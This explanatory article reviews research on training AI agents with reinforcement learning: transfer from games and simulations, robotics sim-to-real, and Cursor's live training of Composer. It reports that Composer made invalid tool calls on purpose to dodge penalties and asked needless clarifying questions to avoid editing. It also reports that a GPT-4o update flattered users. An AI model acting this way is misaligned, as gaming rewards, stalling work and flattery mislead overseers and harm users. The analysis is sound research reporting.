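Training on games gave the best results, but its lead over mathematics was only 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0. The interval accounts for chance variation in the test but not for differences between training runs, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained only one model on each kind of task. The lead also depended on the limit on answer length: mathematics training did better at about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, and the difference at 16,000 was unclear. Games therefore seem to have transferred about as well as mathematics, which is still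 surprising on problems that ask for a direct answer and involve no interaction.

Part of the improvement may come from finishing more answers within the token limit. The base model ran out of tokens in 22.6% of its answers, and the games-trained model in 6.5%. Training on mathematics and code also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so this doesn't by itself explain why games did best.

The comparison also favours games, because the mathematics run used 100 fixed problems, whereas a game can generate new levels indefinitely. The advantage of games may therefore come from the supply of new instances and not from anything special about games. Comparing games with a program that generates new mathematics problems would be fairer.

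The gains didn't clearly extend to established tests of mathematics or software work. The games-trained model scored 78.4% on a set of competition math problems, compared with 78.6% before training. It fixed 7.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, down from 9.6%. On a harder coding benchmark, it fixed 8.9%, up from 8.0%. Neither coding change is clearly different from zero, so a developer who wants a model to fix more bugs would have little reason to train it on these games.

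### Practising over several attempts

Ordinary RL scores each attempt separately, so an agent gets no credit for discovering something that only helps in a later attempt. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, LaMer, that gives the agent up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the agent writes a reflection, and both the reflection and the record of the attempt stay in its context for the next try.

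An action then earns credit for what happens later:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃

This is the credit for an action in the first attempt, ignoring a further discount within each attempt. R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rewards from the three attempts, and γ is normally 0.6. If the agent fails twice and then succeeds, its actions in the first attempt still get credit for 36% of the final reward. Training can therefore favour exploration that fails at first but makes later success more likely.

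Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with several ordinary RL methods, using Qwen3-4B and the same number of training attempts per task. The table shows the strongest ordinary method.

| Environment | RL, first attempt | RL, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

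LaMer was 12 to 19 points better within three attempts, but worse on the first attempt in Minesweeper and WebShop. It also took about twice as long to train, because the attempts have to happen one after another.

The value of this trade-off depends on whether the real task allows another try. A coding agent can run the tests, discard a bad edit and start again. In WebShop, a failed attempt can mean buying the wrong shoes, and few real customers would accept such mistakes as a way for the agent to learn their preferences. The environment also provides a signal when the agent fails, while a real shop might not find out until the customer returns the shoes.

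LaMer also did better than ordinary RL on unfamiliar tasks. In ALFWorld, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of household chore and tested them on two others, cooling an object and moving two objects. Ordinary RL improved success over the untrained model by 24 points on the trained chores and by an average of 15 points on the new ones, or 63% as much. LaMer improved it by 35 points on the trained chores and 34 on the new ones, or 96% as much.

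These shares are high, but the new chores used the same kind of house and the same commands. Cooling a mug in the fridge is much like heating it in the microwave. The experiment therefore shows that LaMer improved transfer to similar tasks, but not whether an agent that learns to explore a house will also explore an unfamiliar company database.

### Random variation in robotics

Roboticists have long used variation to deal with inaccurate simulators, in a method called *domain randomisation*. They randomly change conditions such as lighting, textures, weight and friction during training, so that the robot can't rely on any particular setting. If ξ is one set of conditions and P is the distribution the developer draws them from, training maximises

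J(θ) = E[ J_ξ(θ) ], where ξ ~ P

Here J_ξ is the average reward in a simulator with conditions ξ. Suppose the friction between a robot's gripper and a real mug is unknown but probably lies between 0.3 and 0.8. A robot trained only at 0.6 might learn a grip that drops a more slippery mug. Training across the whole range rewards a grip that works throughout it, including at the real value. But if the range is too wide, the task may become too hard to learn. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that too much irrelevant text hurt performance in the training environment.

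Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Robot VLAs with Generative 3D Worlds*, varied whole scenes as well. A language model designed the tabletop layouts and a 3D generator built them, so the researchers didn't have to design each scene by hand. They started with a vision-language-action model trained on recordings of real robots. They then used RL with domain randomisation in 100 generated scenes to train it to pick up one object and place it on another.

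A physical robot arm's success rate rose from 21.7% before RL to 75% after it, over 12 scenes and 240 trials. The robot succeeded in half of its attempts to move a screwdriver, which wasn't in the RL scenes, compared with none before RL.

In simulation, success rose from 9.7% to 79.8%, so the real-world gain of 53.3 points was 76% of the simulated gain. This is only a rough estimate of how much carried over, because the real scenes differed from the simulated ones. But unlike the language-model experiments, this experiment included a test outside simulation.

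The successful transfer can't be credited to randomisation alone, because Choi and colleagues compared the final robot with the model before any RL, not with a model trained in the same scenes without randomisation. They attribute the transfer to the combination of realistic objects and scenes, randomisation, and a controller that compensates for gravity.

A separate experiment in simulation gives clearer evidence for variety, because it changed the number of training scenes while using the same generator for all of them:

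| Training scenes | Success in those scenes | Success in 50 unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% |

If we use the original model's 9.7% as the baseline throughout, the share carried over rose from about half with one scene to 96% with 50. Success in the training scenes fell, probably because a fixed amount of practice was spread over more scenes. Most of the benefit came from the first 25 scenes. All the scenes involved the same pick-and-place task, so the result doesn't show that more scenes would help a robot with other tasks, such as opening a drawer.

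Developers of language agents can randomise many conditions in a similar way, including tool names, error messages and the layout of a website. Human behaviour is harder to randomise because no one has a plausible range for the ways a client might change their mind, whereas an engineer can measure one for friction. Records of real conversations could help developers choose a range.

### Where the findings agree, and where small models may mislead

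The evidence that varied training environments help is stronger than the evidence that realistic ones do. Choi's group changed the number of scenes and Liu's group added random text, and both changes improved performance in unfamiliar settings while the task stayed the same. Xi and colleagues' finding that training in more environments adds new gains also supports variation, though it concerns environments the model has trained in. Variation could plausibly help large models as well as small ones, because even a very capable model can learn to rely on something that never changes during training.

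Nobody has tested realism as directly. The Corecraft and Sokoban experiments both measured transfer to other simulations. A puzzle might prepare a model well for other simulated tasks, but less well than a realistic environment would for work with real customers. Puzzles don't include problems such as a search tool that silently stops after ten results.

The losses that Liu and colleagues found may be partly due to training an 8-billion-parameter model in a single environment. The much larger GLM 4.6 improved on all four outside benchmarks. But GLM could already do many of the outside tasks, and those benchmarks resembled its training more closely than WebShop resembles Sokoban, so size isn't the only possible explanation. Training several sizes of the same model in both Corecraft and Sokoban would help separate these explanations.

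The effect of state length may also shrink in larger models. Three thousand characters is about a page of text, which a frontier model can read easily, so a developer shouldn't expect better transfer just from making each state longer. A company's full records might still be hard to read, but testing that would be very different from adding a few sentences to a description of a kitchen.

LaMer may offer less to a model that already reflects on its mistakes and explores after a failure. Jiang and colleagues turned off Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode to save time and limited each response to 1,024 tokens. A frontier model with more room to think might already do both. GPT-5.2's mistake with the November orders shows that larger models can still miss a reason to look further, but that agent needed to notice the problem during its first attempt, where LaMer helped least.

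The most useful next experiment would be to train one copy of a large model on Corecraft and another on a simplified Corecraft with equally varied tasks, then test both models on real support requests. If the model trained on the simplified version did just as well, developers could spend less on making environments realistic and more on varying the tasks.

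## How much can a little real-world data do?

A developer can use records of real work in four ways. It can **design environments** around the tasks and tools that the records show customers need. It can **seed a simulator** by training one model on the records to imitate a website or a customer, so that another model can practise with it. It can **fine-tune on real examples** during or after practice in simulation. It can also **train continuously on live users**, with their reactions as rewards. What counts as a little data depends on the use. A robot can benefit from a few dozen recordings, while each update of a live coding model can take billions of tokens.

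### Designing environments around real requests

A developer needs far fewer records to learn what people ask for than to train on their requests. Suppose 30% of requests to a coding agent concern failing tests. A random sample of 1,000 requests will usually give an estimate within 3 percentage points of that share. The developer can then build training environments in roughly the same proportions as real requests, without training on any customer's code.

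Cursor designs much of its training around the way people use its editor. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of tasks modelled on the most common uses. The model trains in the same harness that customers use, and Cursor runs a separate copy of its production backend so that tools such as code search behave as they do in the product. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that one reason for this effort is that the model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake.

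Cursor makes its training less realistic where that helps. It checks tool arguments more strictly than the product does, to encourage precision, and removes some tools. It also penalizes habits that would annoy customers, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

Cursor also uses its own engineers' real sessions as the source of tasks for its internal test, CursorBench. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench. The requests are shorter, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. In one task, an engineer complains that a program reports three failed attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with production logs, ignore unrelated warnings, and trace the error to a fault in a build tool.

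The table compares Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5, the open model from which Cursor built it. All the scores come from Cursor's harness.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | +25.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% | +14.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% | +8.6 |

The gain was largest on the test that most resembles Cursor's training. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to work in Cursor's harness, since Kimi's developer reports 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual with its own set-up, almost the same as Composer 2's score in Cursor's harness. Customers still benefit, because they use Cursor's harness too. An outside comparison also suggests that the fit between model and harness matters. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later Composer 2.5 outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on a coding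 index when all three ran in Cursor's command-line tool.

These results don't show how much the real data helped. Cursor also gave Kimi K2.5 more pretraining on code, and the report doesn't compare the result with a version trained on generic tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% on CursorBench, slightly more than Composer 2, presumably without access to Cursor's records. A large general model could therefore match a smaller one designed around real use, though Composer 2 cost much less to run. The test may also favour the kind of request that Cursor's engineers make, which could differ from what a retailer's programmers need.

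### Teaching a model to imitate the environment

Building environments by hand that closely match real ones is expensive. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, replace the environment with a language model trained on recordings of it. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who deliberately trained models on test questions.) Their system, DreamGym, starts with recorded steps, each with a page, an action and the page that followed. Another model explains why each action led to that result. The researchers then fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce the explanation and the next page.

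During RL, the agent acts and the Llama model simulates what happens next. If the agent clicks on "Total Commits" on a code-hosting site, for example, the simulator writes a plausible list of commits. It also judges whether the agent has completed the task. To keep the simulator's answers accurate, DreamGym gives it the history of the attempt and several similar steps from a store that initially contains real recordings. The simulator also generates harder variants of tasks that the agent solves only some of the time.

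Chen and colleagues compared three ways of training with GRPO. The table averages their results over three agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Where the agent trained | Steps in the original environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| DreamGym | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then original | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

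An attempt often has about ten steps, so 5,000 steps is about 500 attempts. Training on those attempts after practice in DreamGym added about 8 or 9 points in WebShop and ALFWorld, and the agents finished ahead of those trained on 16 times as many original steps. With PPO, another RL algorithm, the advantage was smaller, at about 4 points in WebShop and less than 1 in ALFWorld. The main comparison doesn't include an agent trained on 5,000 original steps alone, which would show directly how much the simulated practice helped.

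The zero in the second row counts only steps taken during RL, so it omits the recordings from the original environment that DreamGym used to build its simulator. In a separate test with different amounts of recorded data, the agent's success rate in WebShop exceeded 50% when the simulator had learned from 10,000 steps. The method is still useful because a developer can reuse old recordings for many rounds of practice, but comparing zero with 80,000 steps overstates the saving.

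On WebArena-Lite, a set of website tasks, the final 5,000 steps brought no improvement. The paper's text gives success rates above 30% there, but its table lists only 9.1% to 14.5% for agents trained in DreamGym. The experiment shows that a little data from a target environment can help a lot after simulated practice. But its "real" environments are themselves benchmarks, and they don't include customers, whose behaviour may be much harder to learn from recordings than WebShop's pages.

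### A few dozen demonstrations for a robot

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a physical robot arm to put an object in a bowl, push a cube of a requested colour, open a drawer and close one. For each task, people steered the arm through 20 to 50 successful demonstrations. Software used these to generate 1,000 successful demonstrations in simulation.

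The model first learned to imitate both sets. It then practised in simulation with RL, while it continued to imitate the real demonstrations. Training tried to make the following total as small as possible:

L = L_RL + β × L_real

L_RL falls as the robot earns more reward in simulation. L_real measures how far the model's actions are from those in the real demonstrations, and β sets its weight. L_real therefore penalizes updates that raise simulated reward but make the model worse at reproducing the real demonstrations.

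The researchers tested two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on the physical arm. These are average success rates over the four tasks:

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| Both, followed by RL in simulation with real demonstrations | 64.0% | 66.1% |

Real data helped more on some tasks than others. In the bowl task, π0.5 succeeded in 6.3% of trials after training only in simulation, 71.9% after training only on real demonstrations, and 81.3% with the full method, so a few dozen real demonstrations were enough for most of the improvement. In the drawer task, however, the success rate was 0% with real demonstrations alone, 10% with simulated demonstrations added, and 65% after RL. Even with up to 200 real demonstrations of the drawer task, models trained by imitation did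 no better than the full method did with far fewer.

The simulated demonstrations were necessary too. Without them, the model had made almost no progress after more than three million steps of RL, probably because it succeeded too rarely to earn useful rewards.

Shi and colleagues evaluated only one trained model per condition and ran 20 trials for each drawer result, so 65% means 13 successes. The broad ranking is therefore more reliable than the individual figures. In the smaller drawer-closing test in *RLinf-VLA*, RL in simulation made the robot's movements more direct but left its success rate unchanged at 8 out of 10. Closing a drawer was the easiest of Shi's tasks for models that had only imitated demonstrations, which left RL little room to help.

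Shi's group also tried heavy domain randomisation without real demonstrations, varying only the textures of the table and background, and reached just 10.9% in the bowl task. Choi's robot did much better without new demonstrations, but it practised in varied scenes and started from a model that could already do part of the task. Better simulation may reduce the need for new demonstrations, especially when earlier training included plenty of real recordings.

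### Putting a price on real data

Before paying for more demonstrations, a developer would like to know how much they are worth. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured something similar for language models. They pretrained models on English text and then fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python. For each model, they calculated how much more Python an untrained model of the same size would have needed to predict new code equally well. They call this amount the *effective data transferred*, D_T, and found that it roughly follows

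D_T = k × (D_F)ᵅ × Nᵝ

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent vocabulary and word position. For transfer from English to Python, the constants are k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, about 100 pages:

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters

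By the formula, a model pretrained on English and then trained on 100 pages of Python is about as good as one trained from scratch on 142 million characters of Python, which is 475 times as much. Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 from their measured curve for the same example, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Fine-tuning data has diminishing returns, so ten times as much Python would raise D_T by only about half, to 215 million characters. Pretraining on data more similar to Python would help more in this example. For models pretrained on an equal mix of English and code in other programming languages, k is 210,000 and α is 0.096, so the original 300,000 characters of Python would give a D_T of about 545 million. If the same pattern held for agents, making training environments more like real work could help more than collecting ten times as much real data.

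But the nearby data in this case was plentiful, at 240 billion characters of code in other languages. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that it is better to train entirely on the target data when there is enough of it. They also found that making a model 10 times larger helped about as much as using 100 times as much Python, which suggests that large models could need much less real data than the small models used in most transfer experiments.

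*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula that separates what pretraining can replace from what it can't. With constants of its own, the prediction error is

L = (G + A × p^−α) × f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data and f is the amount of target data. More pretraining shrinks the part that contains A but doesn't change G. Only target data reduces the error that comes from G, and nothing the developer does reduces E. If G were large between simulated practice and real work, even an unlimited number of simulated tasks couldn't substitute for real examples.

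Neither formula necessarily holds for RL. Hernandez and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and say it is unclear how far their findings extend to RL. A model learning to predict text is shown the correct next token at every step, but an RL agent may get a single reward after thousands of tokens. The RL agent's training data also changes, because the agent produces different attempts as it learns.

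The first formula also can't produce a negative D_T, but RL in one environment often made Xi's agents worse in another. Even in the Python experiments, small models that had first learned English did worse than models trained only on Python when the amount of Python was very large. Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on 1% and 10% of an existing dataset before deciding whether to collect more, and this method may still be useful where the formula's constants don't apply. A developer of agents could do the same with real tasks and see how quickly the gains shrink.

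### A new Composer every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described how it trains Composer on live users. Suppose the retailer's engineer asks for a fix to the discount bug, and the deployed version of Composer edits two files. She might keep the edit, delete it or write back that the discount still applies twice. Cursor's editor records her response.

Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions like this and converts the responses into rewards. It then uses them to update all of the model's weights and tests the new version on CursorBench and other evaluations. If there is no significant decline, Cursor deploys the new version and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, this speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch.

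One difficulty is that GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, and the engineer won't review eight different fixes. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how RLinf's developers ran into this problem when they imitated Cursor's earlier live training of its code-completion model, Tab. They had to replace GRPO with a method that can learn from one response at a time.

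There were also too few users, so a judging model scored the completions instead. After training on 3,000 examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 and outscored a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. But the same judge supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether programmers would have accepted more of the completions.

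Few developers can copy Cursor's method. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that the company training a model usually can't access the environments in which customers use it, and that customers' feedback rarely includes a reward that training can use directly.

### What the live training achieved

Jackson and colleagues report three results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5, in which different users receive different versions:

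- Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%.
- Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.
- Latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%.

They give no error bars, sample sizes or starting rates, and they don't say how many training cycles produced the changes. If the percentages are relative and programmers originally kept 80% of edits, the new rate would be about 81.8%, or 18 more edits kept per 1,000. That would be a modest improvement, but worth having in a product that people use all day.

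Chance probably isn't the biggest concern. In the 80% example, about 3,600 independent edits in each group would make the difference statistically significant. Cursor can collect far more than that. Tab alone handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025, according to RLinf.

It is less clear how well the measures reflect what programmers need. They probably overlap with the rewards, so the test may show mainly that Composer got better at what Cursor trained it to do. A programmer could also keep an edit today and discover on Black Friday that it fails under heavy traffic. Cursor had a commercial interest in the results and chose which ones to publish. (SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and later renamed the editor Grok Build, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports.)

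The gain also came from a large amount of data in absolute terms. Two billion tokens would be less than 0.01% of the 23.8 trillion in Beam's pretraining, but few businesses could supply them quickly. A law firm with 200 lawyers who each make 20 requests a day, at 20,000 tokens per request, would need 25 working days to produce that many, enough for perhaps one of Cursor's five-hour updates.

Cursor still relies heavily on simulation. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. For one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a real codebase and the model has to rebuild it, and the existing tests grade the result. A single codebase can supply many training tasks this way, without waiting for a user to react.

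### Broken tool calls and evasive questions

Training on live users gave Composer new opportunities for reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never earned a negative reward.

If a success is scored 1 and a failure −1, a proper attempt with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6. A broken call is discarded and counts as zero, so it is the better choice. At an 80% chance of success, the proper attempt has an expected reward of 0.6 and becomes the better choice. RL could produce this pattern without the model planning it, because each penalty makes proper attempts at hard requests less likely, and broken calls become more likely as a result. Cursor fixed the problem by treating broken calls as negative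 examples.

In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by not editing. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. A question is sometimes the right response, as when the retailer's engineer names the wrong file. But under this reward, asking another question was never worse than making a risky edit, so Composer's editing rate would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

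This habit could have raised one of the published measures, because users will probably keep a larger share of a model's edits if it edits only when a request is easy. Nothing indicates that this happened in the A/B tests, but the results would have been more useful if they had included the share of requests that led to an edit.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also easier to detect. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas a programmer with work to finish will notice when the model doesn't help. That is plausible for a broken tool call, but detection depends on users disliking the behaviour, and they may enjoy some behaviour that is bad for them.

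### When users liked the wrong answers

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's view, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

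OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. But OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

Users' reactions also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. In a small A/B test, people seemed to like the new model. Other evaluations looked good too, but OpenAI's release decision didn't draw on any that measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong. It finished the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began to restore the previous version on Monday. With Cursor's five-hour cycle, a developer could have trained about nine more versions in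 the two days between the release and OpenAI recognising the problem.

Real conversations didn't prevent the failure because the mismatch was in the reward, the problem that λ measures in Ben-David's bound. Someone who asks whether to quit their job might rate an encouraging answer highly within seconds and regret following it months later. In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

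Long-term satisfaction is a better target but harder to measure. Many users will never report how a model's advice turned out. By the time the rest do, other events will have affected the result, and the model may no longer be in use.

### Feedback on long tasks is rare and late

The same difficulty arises when an agent works for days. Suppose 1,000 programmers each react to 20 short edits a day. The developer gets 20,000 reactions a day. If each programmer instead gives an agent one project that takes a working week, the developer gets about 200 verdicts a day. If Cursor still updated the model every five hours, a verdict on a week-old decision would apply to a model more than 30 versions out of date.

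Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should help with the worry about Black Friday, at least if the project includes a realistic test. But each judgment will cover many more decisions, so the developer may not be able to tell which one caused a failure.

Cursor already has this problem in simulation, where an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added a way to correct individual mistakes. It inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, just before the mistake and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trains the model to produce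 similar probabilities without the hint.

This lets a developer learn more from each long attempt, but only if the developer can find the mistake. A missing tool produces an error message at once. But if the payments team rejects a new discount system after three weeks, the agent may have misread the code on the first day or failed to ask the team what it wanted, and the developer can't tell from the rejection alone which hint to write.

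## How well do frontier models do real work, compared with their test scores?

Automatic tests sometimes pass code that a project's maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into it, would reject. *Research Update*, an August 2025 paper from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, describes an early attempt to measure how often this happens. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken a maintainer between 20 minutes and four hours.

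The agent's code passed the maintainers' hidden tests in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Of the four that had passed, one left out part of what the task asked for, three lacked proper documentation, and all lacked adequate tests of their own.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring a passing attempt up to standard, and 42 minutes across all 15 attempts. The maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to write the original solutions. So although none of the code was ready to merge, starting from it might have saved nearly half the work. But the estimates are rough, and in a separate trial METR had found that experienced programmers on such projects worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

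### What maintainers would merge

For a larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers review 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and most of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models wrote them, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers which pull requests came from AI.

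The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human-written solutions in the sample, even though the projects had merged all of them years before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores based on tests. The unadjusted difference was 35 points, so about 11 points came from maintainers being strict or inconsistent with everyone's code.

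The other 24 points have several causes. The maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style and others because they left the bug in place or broke other code. A model that ignores a project's conventions may only need to be told what they are, but one that leaves the bug in place has failed at the task in a way the tests didn't detect. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after reading the maintainer's comments. METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, and expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems.

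The 24 points are the gap between two standards of success. We can't tell from them what share of RL's gain carried over, because that would require code the same models wrote before RL.

The difference looks larger when expressed as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures rely on extrapolation because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths, so the size of the gap, a factor of six, is less certain than its direction.

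It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. Much stronger models have appeared since Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may no longer apply to current models.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". But when METR's maintainers did a small check of solutions that had failed the tests, they found a valid solution for only one of 27 issues. If tests reject valid solutions more often elsewhere, the test score understates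 how often a model solves the problem, while still overstating how often maintainers would merge the code.

Some newer benchmarks try to apply the maintainers' standard directly. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers helped create. A solution passes only if it has no fault that would make a maintainer reject it. Cognition, which sells coding agents, reports that its graders wrongly accept bad solutions 81% less often than those of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark. A standard like this could remove much of the disagreement between test results and maintainers' judgments, but the model still gets a well-prepared task and doesn't have to work out what a colleague wants.

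### Tasks an agent can check for itself

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt compares models' 50% time horizons on different kinds of task. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, he estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer than on METR's own suite of tasks. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, he thinks it is 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's suite.

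For example, if a model had a horizon of 10 hours on METR's suite, these estimates would put its horizon at about 200 hours, or five working weeks, on easily checked software tasks. On typical company tasks, its horizon would be only 3 to 5 hours, less than a working day.

Greenblatt attributes the long horizon to the agent's ability to write tests and keep improving its work against them. A bad decision then rarely ruins the project, because a test fails and the agent tries something else. Tasks that are easy to check are also easier to train on. But he thinks it matters much more whether the agent can check the work itself than whether the developer can readily check it.

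If that is right, much of the advantage comes from feedback during the job rather than from similarity to the training tasks. The retailer could get better work from the same model by giving it a realistic copy of the shop and a list of discounts that should apply. This would narrow the gap between test scores and real use without retraining the model.

Some of Greenblatt's evidence comes from his own trials, in which he coordinated AI agents with software he wrote. He gave the agents two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. They did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. In one project, the result approached or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, much of which he could reuse, and sometimes had to remind the agents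 of their priorities or tell them to keep going.

The agents did less well on an AI research task that required improving something already well optimised. He tentatively estimates that their progress would take a strong professional between a few days and just over a week. He also cites demonstrations by others, including a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer) that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

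These estimates are Greenblatt's own judgement. He doesn't identify his two large projects, so other people can't check how much work the agents did. He also didn't calculate a success rate over a large sample of tasks, which is how METR estimates a time horizon. He considers a factor well above 100 plausible, so the figure of 20 is uncertain. He had previously expected about 4. He gives no experiment to support the shorter horizon on company tasks, though he reports that poor judgement was the main obstacle when he tried to automate safety research.

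A 50% horizon is also less useful than it seems, because the agent fails about half the time on tasks of that length. Greenblatt thinks the horizon at 90% reliability is much shorter, even on easily checked tasks. A company that needs nine out of ten projects to succeed would have to give the agent much smaller projects or pay someone to step in.

### One company's attempt to double its output

Companies can measure how much more work gets done with coding agents, although the increase depends on their staff as well as on the model. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests merged per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

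The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI, at the April 2026 level of use, multiplied output by 1.46.

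The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two alternative statistical methods give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. Even the 14% estimate comes from an unusually favourable case, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

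Slow adoption explains part of the delay in reaching the target. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months of use, according to a less conservative estimate. Developers may have learned which tasks to delegate and how to describe them. But the models also improved during this period, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

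Review was a second obstacle. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

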